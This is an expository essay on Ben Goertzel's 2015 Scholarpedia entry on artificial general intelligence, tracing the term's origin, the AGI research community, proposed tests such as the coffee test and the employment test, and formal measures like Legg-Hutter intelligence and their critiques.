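# Ben Goertzel's Scholarpedia Article "Artificial General Intelligence" (2015)

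## The term "AGI", its research field and its first tests, 1997 to 2013

"Artificial General Intelligence" is an encyclopedia entry that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote for Scholarpedia in 2015. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an engineered system whose intelligence isn't limited to a fixed set of tasks and carries over to unfamiliar ones. The term also refers to the field that studies such systems. The entry contrasts AGI with more specialized AI and surveys ways to define, test and build it. It condenses a 48-page overview that Goertzel (2014) published the previous December in the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence.

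People read the entry partly because its author, Goertzel, did more than anyone else to spread the term "AGI". The AGI Society also recommends it, listing it second on its *General Introductions* page, after Wikipedia's article. When large language models arrived, Goertzel reused parts of it, "with heavy edits and updates", in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023).

Scholarpedia looks like Wikipedia and runs on the same software, but named experts write its articles. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich started it in February 2006. According to the front-page rules quoted in Open Access News's *Scholarpedia* (2006), an invited or elected expert wrote each article, anonymous reviewers checked it, and a curator, typically the author, decided which later changes to accept. From October 2011 anyone could propose an article if an editor or curator sponsored it. According to a later self-description,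 reproduced in beSpacific's *Scholarpedia*, the site also requires at least two experts to approve an article publicly. This procedure is a reasonable check that an author knows the subject, but it doesn't produce a consensus statement. The entry is Goertzel's account of the field, which matters because AGI is such an unsettled topic.

### Narrow AI and the case for a new name

Most AI around 2000 was what Goertzel and his colleagues called narrow AI, meaning programs that perform specific tasks and usually need human reprogramming when the task or context changes. The standard example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) noted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its chess skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.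 Specialization was also part of why it won. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) remarked in *Essentials of general intelligence* that if IBM had also designed Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients, it would not have become champion.

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s had wanted something broader, but most of their successors dropped the goal because it proved so hard. By the time Goertzel and the software developer Cassio Pennachin set out to revive it, the goal had become faintly embarrassing. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they complained that colleagues treated such work like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. They answered that nothing in known science rules out AGI, whereas physical law rules out perpetual motion.

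A more substantial disagreement concerned whether solving small problems in isolation would contribute significantly to solving the larger problem of general intelligence. Much narrow research presupposed that it would. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed only in part. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Voss was less critical and held that specialized research would eventually converge with AGI, but slowly and inefficiently. Neither side could point to a working general system, and Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet".

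### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, before the research field existed, in a paper on future weapons for a nanotechnology conference. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for a revolution in military affairs. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's use of the phrase some years after he started using it himself.

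Goertzel himself came to the term around 2002, when he and Pennachin were editing a collection of papers by researchers with ambitions like theirs. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, so he emailed friends for alternatives. According to Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term they chose. Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the other suggestions.

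Voss, however, said in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had chosen the term together. Both accounts could be true if Legg proposed the phrase and the others discussed it. Goertzel has since named Voss, Legg and the computer scientist Pei Wang as taking part in the discussion. When Voss put his chapter online in August 2002, he announced the forthcoming book as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", so the new phrase seems to have started as part of a subtitle.

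Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI", the term used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It implied that a machine like Deep Blue was weak, which seemed needlessly insulting. Philosophers had also already taken the term, which John Searle used for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "AGI" had the advantage of echoing general intelligence in psychology, the "g factor" that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Still, Goertzel had reservations about all three words in "AGI", because "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system will ever be totally general, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

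The book took years to appear, and its participants disagree about when it came out. Goertzel dates it to 2005. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, gives 2006. The catalogued date, 2007, is the one to cite. Goertzel's dates are generally a bit inexact, and he gives both 2009 and 2010 for his first meeting with Gubrud, at the second AGI conference. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had no name until then and that "in this book we christen it".

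### A community forms

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, interviewed Goertzel for *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Goertzel said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. He worked with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, and persuaded him that AGI systems could solve the biology of life extension. Klein tried for a while to raise money from investors, without success, and decided that they should first raise the profile of the whole subject.

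The result was a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free, and the two men, mostly Klein, covered the costs from their own limited funds. About forty researchers came, by Wang's count. Goertzel says he fully realized there how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of their reputations. The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and there has been one every year since. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence began in 2009. It was more Wang's project than Goertzel's, and Wang deliberately published few papers to keep the quality up.

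Goertzel wanted the conferences to be neutral about method. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one particular way of reaching it. He believes the community-building had a serious effect on AI, but grants that nobody can know how the field would have developed without it.

### The first tests

Researchers pursuing general intelligence need a way to tell when they have achieved it. Chess once seemed to be a suitable test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* cites a 1958 claim by Allen Newell and his colleagues that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so researchers needed a test that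 a specialist program could not pass.

The older model was Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a program must pass for a human in a typed conversation. Turing was arguing with people who thought machine intelligence impossible, and he wanted to show that intelligence is a matter of behaviour rather than some mystical quality. Pennachin and Goertzel considered passing the test sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. An intelligent program without a body need not talk convincingly about ageing or the flu, and humans would do badly if they had to pass for machines, since they can't calculate as fast as even a pocket calculator. Some philosophers doubt that passing the test is even sufficient. In Searle's Chinese Room argument, someone who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols might produce perfect answers without understanding Chinese.

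Turing's proposal also leaves many details unspecified. MIRI used the $100,000 Loebner Prize as a concrete version, though the prize's organizers had not fixed the final conditions. Roughly, a program would have to fool half the judges in a free thirty-minute conversation and also interpret sound and images.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. He then relaxed the test slightly to require only the capability to automate economically important jobs, whether or not anyone automates them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. He argued for systems that have minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for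 each job.

To settle which jobs a machine should be able to do and how to check, MIRI suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI conceded that this was rather unfair, because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. It argued, however, that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime of training for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. MIRI said this test seemed the hardest of the four it compared, and leaned towards using it as a working definition of AGI.

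Goertzel proposed his own test in 2012, the robot college student test. A robot must enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as humans do, and get its degree. He would then agree that someone had created an AGI. The test presumably appeals because a degree requires many different courses, none of them designed with the robot in mind. But a test like this produces a result only at the end, and Goertzel came to regard measuring partial progress as the more controversial problem.

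### The roadmap workshop

A group of AGI researchers had already tried to define intermediate milestones. They met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009, and Adams, Goertzel and ten others published the results in AI Magazine in 2012. They mapped human development along two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual ability, from the infant's perception and movement to the abstract reasoning of adolescents and adults. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through speech, help from others and the tools of their culture. The group placed test scenarios on this map as milestones but set no order for reaching them, to avoid favouring one camp. Researchers in deep learning and robotics often want to start with perception and movement, while logicians prefer to start with language and inference.

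Adams and colleagues count seven scenarios. Six have their own headings. The seventh seems to be Nilsson's goal, which sits at the far corner of the map as full human-level AGI.

In the video-game scenario, a system must learn to play many different games, including new ones that its developers have never seen. Its only inputs are the picture, the sound and the score, which it receives as a kind of pleasure or pain. It can act only through the controller, has no access to a game's code, and must work out everything else by experiment. The games might range from Pong, or something simpler, to three-dimensional games such as Half-Life. The scenario is meant to show general learning and the ability to weigh the long-term consequences of an action, so excellence at any single game counts for little.

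The scenario for story and scene comprehension tests whether a system can connect perception, language and thought. The system must analyse a story and retell it in another form, such as a film sequence. It must also describe in words what happens in a film or cartoon. Researchers could give children the same material and compare the results directly. The authors acknowledged as a weakness that the test ignores the system's interaction with its surroundings, since many people argue that only a motivated, interacting system could become generally intelligent.

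Three more scenarios follow a child through education:

- **Preschool:** a robot or a virtual character plays and learns among blocks, balls and conversation. In one task, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the system must say where Sam thinks the ball is.
- **Reading:** the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the usual assessments. It has to understand the pictures as well as the text, and to criticize what it reads.
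- **High school:** the system joins a real class as an avatar on a big screen. Hidden staff may handle speech recognition and the like for it, but it must keep up academically and get on with the other students.

The last scenario, the coffee test, comes from a July 2007 interview with PC World in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever manage to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. The roadmap group turned his remark into a test and called it the Wozniak Test. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on both nanotechnology and AI, was one of the twelve authors, but the article doesn't credit the test to any one of them.

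The robot starts at the front door of a typical house. It must knock or ring, explain itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of AI, and go in when invited. Then it must find the kitchen, the supplies and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. A shorter version by Goertzel and co-authors, which MIRI quotes, requires only that the machine go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee.

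Adams and colleagues offered this as an equivalent of the Turing test for machines with bodies, and as a special case of Nilsson's employment test. Most ten-year-olds can manage it with a little practice. It is hard for a robot because nobody has set up the problem in advance, so the robot has to combine vision, movement, speech and planning, and notice for itself what needs solving. Adams and colleagues thought that cheating would be extremely difficult, because kitchens vary so much that a general ability to learn household chores would be the only economical solution. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about engineering costs. MIRI gave Google's driverless car as a cautionary example. Its task might once have looked like proof of general intelligence, but the car managed it with the help of very precise maps made beforehand.

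The roadmap group worried that someone could take a similar shortcut with their scenarios as a whole, by writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a switch to choose between them. They didn't rule out that human intelligence works like that, but they didn't want to encourage the approach. They therefore recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in surroundings that the developers could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one. They also gave a rule of thumb, which they said was not a precise measure. Doing well on tasks that covered a quarter of the human competencies on their list, in several scenarios, would be interesting progress. Covering half would be very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent the system's makers could claim to have almost reached the goal.

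Goertzel had a stake in these developments. His CV lists him as founder and chairman, since 2008, of the OpenCog Foundation, which coordinates an international team building open-source software aimed at AGI (Goertzel, 2021). OpenCog grew out of Novamente, his earlier system that combined ideas from several kinds of AI. The preschool scenario came from work he and a co-author had published in 2009. In the book that launched the term, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that an integrative approach like Novamente's had "an excellent chance of making it to the AGI finish line", though they added that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy".

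## The 2014 journal overview: what general intelligence is and how to measure it

Goertzel's overview, "Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects", appeared on 30 December 2014 in the AGI Society's journal. He surveyed the work of researchers who had returned to AI's original ambition of general intelligence comparable to people's and perhaps eventually greater. He reviewed definitions of AGI, sorted existing designs into four approaches and evaluated ways to measure general intelligence. Its natural readers are researchers, including AI specialists outside the AGI community who wanted to know what that community had achieved.

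Measuring general intelligence requires some view of what it is, and the field had no agreed definition. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Goertzel didn't think this mattered much in practice. His 2023 paper pointed out that biologists study viruses despite having no precise definition of life. The comparison is fair but limited, because biologists rarely need to rank organisms by how alive they are, whereas AGI researchers want to know which of two systems is more intelligent.

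In the same paper, he adapted text from the 2015 entry to describe the main approaches to characterizing general intelligence, which were pragmatic, psychological, mathematical and adaptationist. He also included "open-ended intelligence", the ability of a system to keep itself going in unpredictable situations while becoming something beyond what it was. This idea is a later addition that draws on work from 2017, and it seems hard to score.

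### Practical and psychological characterizations

On the pragmatic view, a machine has human-level general intelligence once it can do most of what people do for pay. Goertzel's main example is Nilsson's employment test. The Turing test is also pragmatic, but a machine passes it by imitating people, while Nilsson cared only about whether the machine could do useful work. The advantage of the pragmatic view is that people can apply it without a theory of the mind, as when an employer checks whether a machine has done the accounts correctly.

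The drawback is that it takes humans as the standard. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, called human-level definitions intuitive but anthropocentric. He also found them ambiguous, because performance across a broad range of tasks can be quantified in so many ways. Goertzel had a related complaint about the phrase "human-level". Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so a machine that matched people at everything would be vastly superhuman at some things.

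It is also unclear whether doing the jobs is enough. Goertzel granted in 2023 that a chatbot with a somewhat better grip on reality, connected to suitable tools and machinery, might come quite close to meeting the pragmatic criterion. Yet he argued in the same paper that incrementally improving such systems was not a viable route to human-level AGI, so he evidently thought general intelligence required more than completing a list of jobs.

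Psychologists have tried to identify the abilities that underlie performance. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Lewis Terman introduced the intelligence quotient in 1916. Later psychologists doubted that intelligence is a single capacity, and Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences distinguishes nine kinds, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal intelligence. A single number might summarize a mind if Spearman was right, but if Gardner was, an AGI would need a separate score for each kind of intelligence, and two systems could each be ahead in some respects.

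The psychological approach is attractive because a short test can reveal a lot about abilities it doesn't directly examine. But this depends on correlations found in humans, which machines need not share. Goertzel gave an example in a 2011 online discussion: people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved them reasonably well had no useful capabilities. Wang and Goertzel had largely set aside the psychologists' concept of general intelligence (g) as irrelevant to AGI. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, called this premature at best, though they also stressed how widely psychologists disagree about whether general intelligence exists. That disagreement is a good reason not to base a machine test on g, whatever g turns out to explain about people.

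### The Legg-Hutter measure

A mathematical definition can leave humans out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to score an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions, gives back observations and rewards, and could be simulated by a computer program. It could be a maze, a game of noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent, or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The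 weights must shrink in some such way because there are infinitely many computable environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity.

Suppose only three environments existed. A specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others, and a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. If the shortest descriptions of these environments take 2, 3 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The specialist gets 0.25 and the generalist gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the generalist ranks higher, as one would hope from a measure of general intelligence. Now suppose the second and third environments take 5 bits each.

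| Description lengths | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 3 bits | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2, 5 and 5 bits | 1/4, 1/32, 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The specialist now scores higher, although neither agent's abilities have changed. Four bits each would have been enough for this, since the generalist would then score 0.225.

One strength of the measure is that it gives a single number for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Legg and Hutter reported that it ranked simple learning algorithms in a sensible order. Goertzel's intuition was that it would rank humans above worms and rocks but far below the maximum, which also seems right.

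Nobody can calculate it exactly, however, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) instead uses a finite list of weighted tasks, which makes the sum easy to compute but requires somebody to choose the weights. Bennett was not worried that the measure can't be calculated exactly, since researchers can approximate it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, to the measure's preference for simplicity. It endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. One can accept that rule and still doubt the measure, because the rule is about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple environment is better evidence of intelligence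 than success in a complicated one.

### Which language should the descriptions use?

The length of a description depends on the programming language. A program that takes 3 bits in one language might take 5 in another, so the two rows of the table could describe the same three environments in different languages. For theoretical purposes, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

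The standard mathematical answer to this worry is that an interpreter of fixed length can translate between any two such languages, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. That is good enough for prediction, because a predictor that starts with an awkward language makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. In the Legg-Hutter measure, though, K is in an exponent, so two extra bits cut an environment's weight to a quarter, and interpreters can be far longer than two bits.

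Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how bad this can get. It is notable that one of the measure's inventors co-wrote the proof. They considered AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all computable environments and so achieves the maximum Legg-Hutter score in its own language. Their construction works as follows:

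1. Pick any behaviour that a program could produce, such as always turning left.
2. Define an environment that pays out in the usual way as long as the agent keeps turning left, and pays nothing ever again once the agent does anything else.
3. Choose a language in which this environment has a very short description, so that it carries a very large weight.

In that language, turning left forever is the best policy as long as the expected reward is reasonable. AIXI would follow that policy and never learn whether the punishment was real, because it would never turn right. Agents are worse off than predictors in this respect, because a predictor sees the next piece of data whatever it guesses. Leike and Hutter concluded that any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum in some language, and that AIXI itself can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses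 a different language from its own. They called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

Bennett built on this result. He argued that intelligence is not a property of software alone, because what a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its environment, which includes the people who decide whether it has succeeded. A change in either can make a successful program fail. This seems right about performance in general, but the proof is a stronger objection to the measure because it holds even when the hardware is perfect and the rewards are beyond dispute.

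The obvious reply is that a language in which "turn left or suffer forever" is among the simplest possible worlds is a perverse choice, and that one should use a natural language instead. Leike and Hutter acknowledged that one of their other constructions was unnatural, but in 2015 they saw no prospect of defining "natural". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, a condition that any class of natural machines would have to meet. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more conventionally that if everyone agrees on one minimal machine, the hidden constants stay small and the exact choice matters little. But that argument concerns prediction, where Leike and Hutter had already granted that the choice is fairly harmless.

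Hernández-Orallo (2026) gave the most practical reply in *Artificiality's First Exam*, using a large language model as the reference machine. The descriptions are then phrases in ordinary language, and a phrase takes fewer bits the more probable it is under the model. He added the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to work out the answer. "The kings and queens of England" scores low on this scale, whereas a minimal Turing machine would need the whole list spelled out.

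Hernández-Orallo built a test from this, in which a system must continue a sequence whose rule has a known complexity in bits. Each extra bit doubles the search effort. Twelve language models did worse as the complexity increased, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The test still depends on the choice of language, and he chose one that encodes human culture. He can defend that choice, but it gives up the neutrality that made the Legg-Hutter measure attractive. The test also covers one family of problems instead of every computable environment.

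Goertzel had already given up on neutrality in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), which modified the measure so that the user states how much each goal and environment counts. Two people with different priorities can then get different rankings, but they can see why. That seems the better way to read the toy example too. The table shows which agent is preferable given certain weights, and someone still has to argue for those weights.

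### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang objected to treating intelligence as a total of achievements, and defined it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a system is more intelligent if it can adapt to a wider range of environments while short of time, memory and information. AIXI, by contrast, has unlimited computing power.

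Wang (2022) made the difference precise in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*. Let S(t) be how well a system solves problems at time t. An ordinary program has a constant S(t), however high. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, while an adaptive system keeps improving. Wang called the level of S(t) skill and its rate of increase, S′(t), intelligence. He noted that the original IQ also resembled a rate, since it divided a child's mental age by their actual age. The distinction rarely matters for humans, because they start from similar points and their skills roughly show how fast they learned. Computer systems can start at any skill level, so their current scores don't show which learns faster.

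This approach explains better than the others why Deep Blue's chess didn't amount to general intelligence. It also allows for a highly intelligent robot that has senses nothing like ours and would fail every human exam. Bennett preferred Wang's definition partly because it also implies an ability to achieve goals in many environments.

A rate of improvement is hard to measure because it requires a scale on which a gain from 10 to 20 means the same as a gain from 80 to 90, and few tests provide one. Wang himself thought it meaningless to compare systems whose designers had very different ideas of intelligence. Even versions of NARS, his own reasoning system, could be ranked only partially, because one version might adapt better in some domains and worse in others.

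Bennett's formal version has a similar problem. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. In the toy case, the description language then no longer affects the result, but the pass mark does. At a pass mark of 0.5, the generalist passes in all three environments and beats the specialist. At 0.7, the specialist passes in one and the generalist in none.

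### Why partial progress is hard to measure

Goertzel concluded in the overview that finished human-level AGI may be relatively easy to recognize, for example by using the Turing test or by seeing whether a robot can graduate from school or university. He thought that measures of partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic". Goertzel (2008) had drawn the same contrast on his blog, where he suggested giving early AGI systems online school tests.

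Even tests for a finished system are open to dispute. Someone who accepts Wang's definition will say that a university degree shows that a robot has skills but not how it acquired them. Wang held that a single test provides evidence but can't settle whether a system is generally intelligent. Still, a robot that completed university would impress nearly everyone, whereas researchers disagree sharply about what a partly finished system should be able to do.

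In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) noticed that researchers disagree about proposed tests such as the coffee test and learning unfamiliar video games. Some think a given test captures the core of the AGI problem, while others, with different theories, expect a special-purpose program to pass it. The only way to find out who is right is for many people to try hard to build such a program over a long period.

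Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty is inherent in general intelligence. Their explanation starts from "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that the parts of a mind produce human-level intelligence only by working together. In their example, a system with all ten of its critical components reaches human level. With eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They stressed that nobody has a list of such components, and that the numbers only illustrate the idea.

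If synergy were the only assumption, an unfinished system would do badly on tests, but its low score might be accurate because it can't do much. So they added a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", which is that for any given task, some program much simpler than six of the ten components performs much better than those six do. This could be true because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which matched their experience with OpenCog. If the assumption holds, then on every test some narrow program will beat a partly built AGI, so ranking them by score will put the wrong system first.

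Goertzel and Wigmore admitted that they had proved nothing. In the comments below the post, Tom Michael, who worked in brain injury assessment, offered some support from neuropsychology. He wrote that abilities such as planning need several processes at once, so damage in different places can produce the same deficit. But he also said these abilities divide into many parts that injury can affect separately. That suggests a damaged mind loses some functions and keeps others, which fits less well with the idea that a mind hardly works at all when three parts in ten are missing.

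The hypothesis is also convenient for anyone whose long project has produced little. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers needn't worry much about compelling intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI may be no more use than two-thirds of a brain. They insisted that they would love to have a rigorous test, not least to persuade sceptics and funders, and there's no need to doubt them. But if promising and hopeless projects both produce poor intermediate results, a funder can judge them only by their designers' theories.

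Several readers objected that the answer is simply to use better tests, and Goertzel's replies are more informative than the post itself:

- **A prize for text compression:** he expected small gains to come from tweaking existing compressors, and large gains to be extremely hard, with perhaps nothing achievable in between.
- **A battery of many different tasks:** a collection of specialized programs would outperform an AGI until the AGI was rather advanced. The ranking would also depend on how much each task counts, which is the same problem as the weights in the Legg-Hutter measure.
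- **A record of how the system learned:** a developer could program in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually.
- **Varied tasks that nobody has announced in advance:** he agreed that this "does have promise", because nobody could prepare a special program for each task.

The last reply is a large concession, because the argument from tricky synergy needs a simple program that beats the unfinished AGI on each task, and someone must be able to write that program before the test. With unfamiliar tasks, a system has to work out what to do for itself. Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a benchmark of this kind in the same year, in which a person coaches a machine through an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar place.

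Goertzel also predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in a large jump and make steady progress after that. Unlike a general doubt about measurement, evidence could count against this prediction. Hernández-Orallo's test could help check it because it can generate fresh problems at any level of difficulty. His ability scores for the twelve models had a correlation of 0.76 with a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, so a test can detect differences of degree between at least some AI systems. A defender of Goertzel could answer that continuing sequences is a narrow task, or that these models don't depend on synergy among components. The second answer would mean that the difficulty comes from designs like OpenCog rather than from AGI in general. An anonymous commenter made this point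 in 2011, and Goertzel agreed that researchers can measure progress within an approach if they trust the approach.

Goertzel kept looking for a measure. In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a standard set of queries covering the main aspects of human-like intelligence, and a score for how well a system answers them. Google DeepMind took up a similar project in March 2026. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) wrote that the field still lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence, and announced a public competition to build them.

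## The 2015 Scholarpedia entry: narrow AI, AGI and four research approaches

Goertzel wrote the overview for researchers who wanted to know how AGI research was progressing. In the Scholarpedia entry, he had to explain to general readers what AGI is and why anyone would treat it as a separate subject. He begins by contrasting narrow AI with AGI, claims that building one is a different kind of task from building the other, and surveys four approaches to building AGI. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel quotes verbatim that claim and one sentence about neural networks and similar systems. He edited the rest of what he took from the entry, so the paper's definitions and lists use his 2023 wording, though the argument is older.

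### Narrow AI and AGI

Goertzel describes three limitations of narrow AI. A narrow system is intelligent only at a specific set of tasks, it can't apply what it has learned to very different contexts, and it can't interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world. For example, a program that detects skin cancer in photographs may need retraining when the clinic buys a new camera, while a dermatologist adjusts within minutes and also notices when the patient is worried about something else.

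The distinction between narrow AI and AGI is harder to apply when a program covers several tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo could play only Go, but its successor AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with a single method. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, still counts AlphaZero as narrow, because it reached its skill by playing itself more than five million times and not by generalizing. An AGI that had learned chess would apply some of that expertise to shogi. Generalization seems the right criterion, because the number of tasks a system can perform is a poor predictor of how it will handle a new one.

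"AGI" itself has several related meanings. According to Goertzel, it can refer to an engineered system's capacity to:

- show roughly the same sort of general intelligence as people;
- show intelligence that extends beyond a highly specific set of tasks;
- generalize what it has learned, even to contexts very different in kind from any it has met;
- take a broad view and interpret its tasks flexibly in relation to the world at large.

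A system can satisfy some items on this list without satisfying the others. A machine with alien senses and interests might satisfy every item except resemblance to a person, so Goertzel bases his own usage on the other three. A program with ten thousand separate skills arguably satisfies the second item but not the third.

Goertzel doesn't think the lack of one agreed definition does much harm. Besides the comparison with "life" in biology, he points out that "AI" has no agreed definition either. Most researchers don't count linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as AI, but they disagree about more flexible ways of fitting curves. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel treat the exact definition of AGI as part of what researchers have to find out.

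That position is reasonable for researchers, but it works less well for anyone who has to decide whether a particular system qualifies as AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* argues that people need a clearer understanding of the term to test for AGI and manage its arrival. A contract or law that mentions AGI has to use one of the four overlapping meanings, even if engineers can work with all of them.

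### What researchers broadly agree on

Although general intelligence has no settled definition, Goertzel thinks researchers broadly agree that it involves achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, handling problems that a system's creators didn't anticipate, and transferring knowledge from one problem to another. They also agree that people have more of it than existing AI programs and apparently more than other animals, although nobody has a clear way to compare species, even cats and dogs. He adds eighteen traits that usually go with general intelligence, from reasoning and creativity to self-preservation. Self-preservation seems out of place on this list, since a machine could presumably be very clever without caring whether it survived.

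Unlimited generality is probably impossible for any system with realistic time and memory. Every real system will learn some things far more efficiently than others, and some tasks unacceptably slowly. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe give the example that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen. They call a totally general system "a fiction", though perhaps a useful one in mathematics. Pennachin and Goertzel had similarly noted that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

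Goertzel considers it quite unlikely that humans have the highest possible general intelligence, even for the goals and environment to which evolution adapted them. If he is right, human-level AGI would be a milestone that matters to people, but there would be no special reason for progress to stop there.

### The core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis is that creating and studying synthetic intelligences with "sufficiently broad" scope (for example, at human level or above) and strong generalization is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying ones with significantly narrower scope and weaker generalization. He therefore denies that engineers will get from narrow systems to general ones by degrees, even if generality itself comes in degrees.

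Goertzel says he articulated this idea in 2014 but cites the 2015 entry for it. The 2014 date fits the overview better, so he may have written it there first. He says he and many others had discussed the idea long before it had a label.

The hypothesis is about the work of building and studying intelligent systems, so showing that a general system behaves very differently from a narrow one would not be enough to support it. Continuing the same process can change behavior greatly, as when water left on the heat turns to steam. A general system produced by ordinary improvements would count against the hypothesis. For example, engineers might widen a narrow system's range a little at a time, keep its basic design, and eventually find that it could handle problems unlike any in its training.

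Evidence in favour would be narrow systems that kept gaining skill without getting any better at tasks outside their range, especially if a successful general system turned out to need parts that they lacked. Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy would explain this pattern, because it implies that the parts of a mind are of little use until nearly all of them are in place.

Neither result would fully settle the matter, because Goertzel doesn't specify how broad is "sufficiently broad" or which differences count as qualitative. Any long development includes design changes, and a defender of the hypothesis could later call one of them the qualitative step. The hypothesis is therefore more useful as a reason to look for whatever general systems need and narrow ones don't than as a prediction. According to Goertzel, most researchers around the AGI conferences accepted some version of it but disagreed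 about what that extra requirement was.

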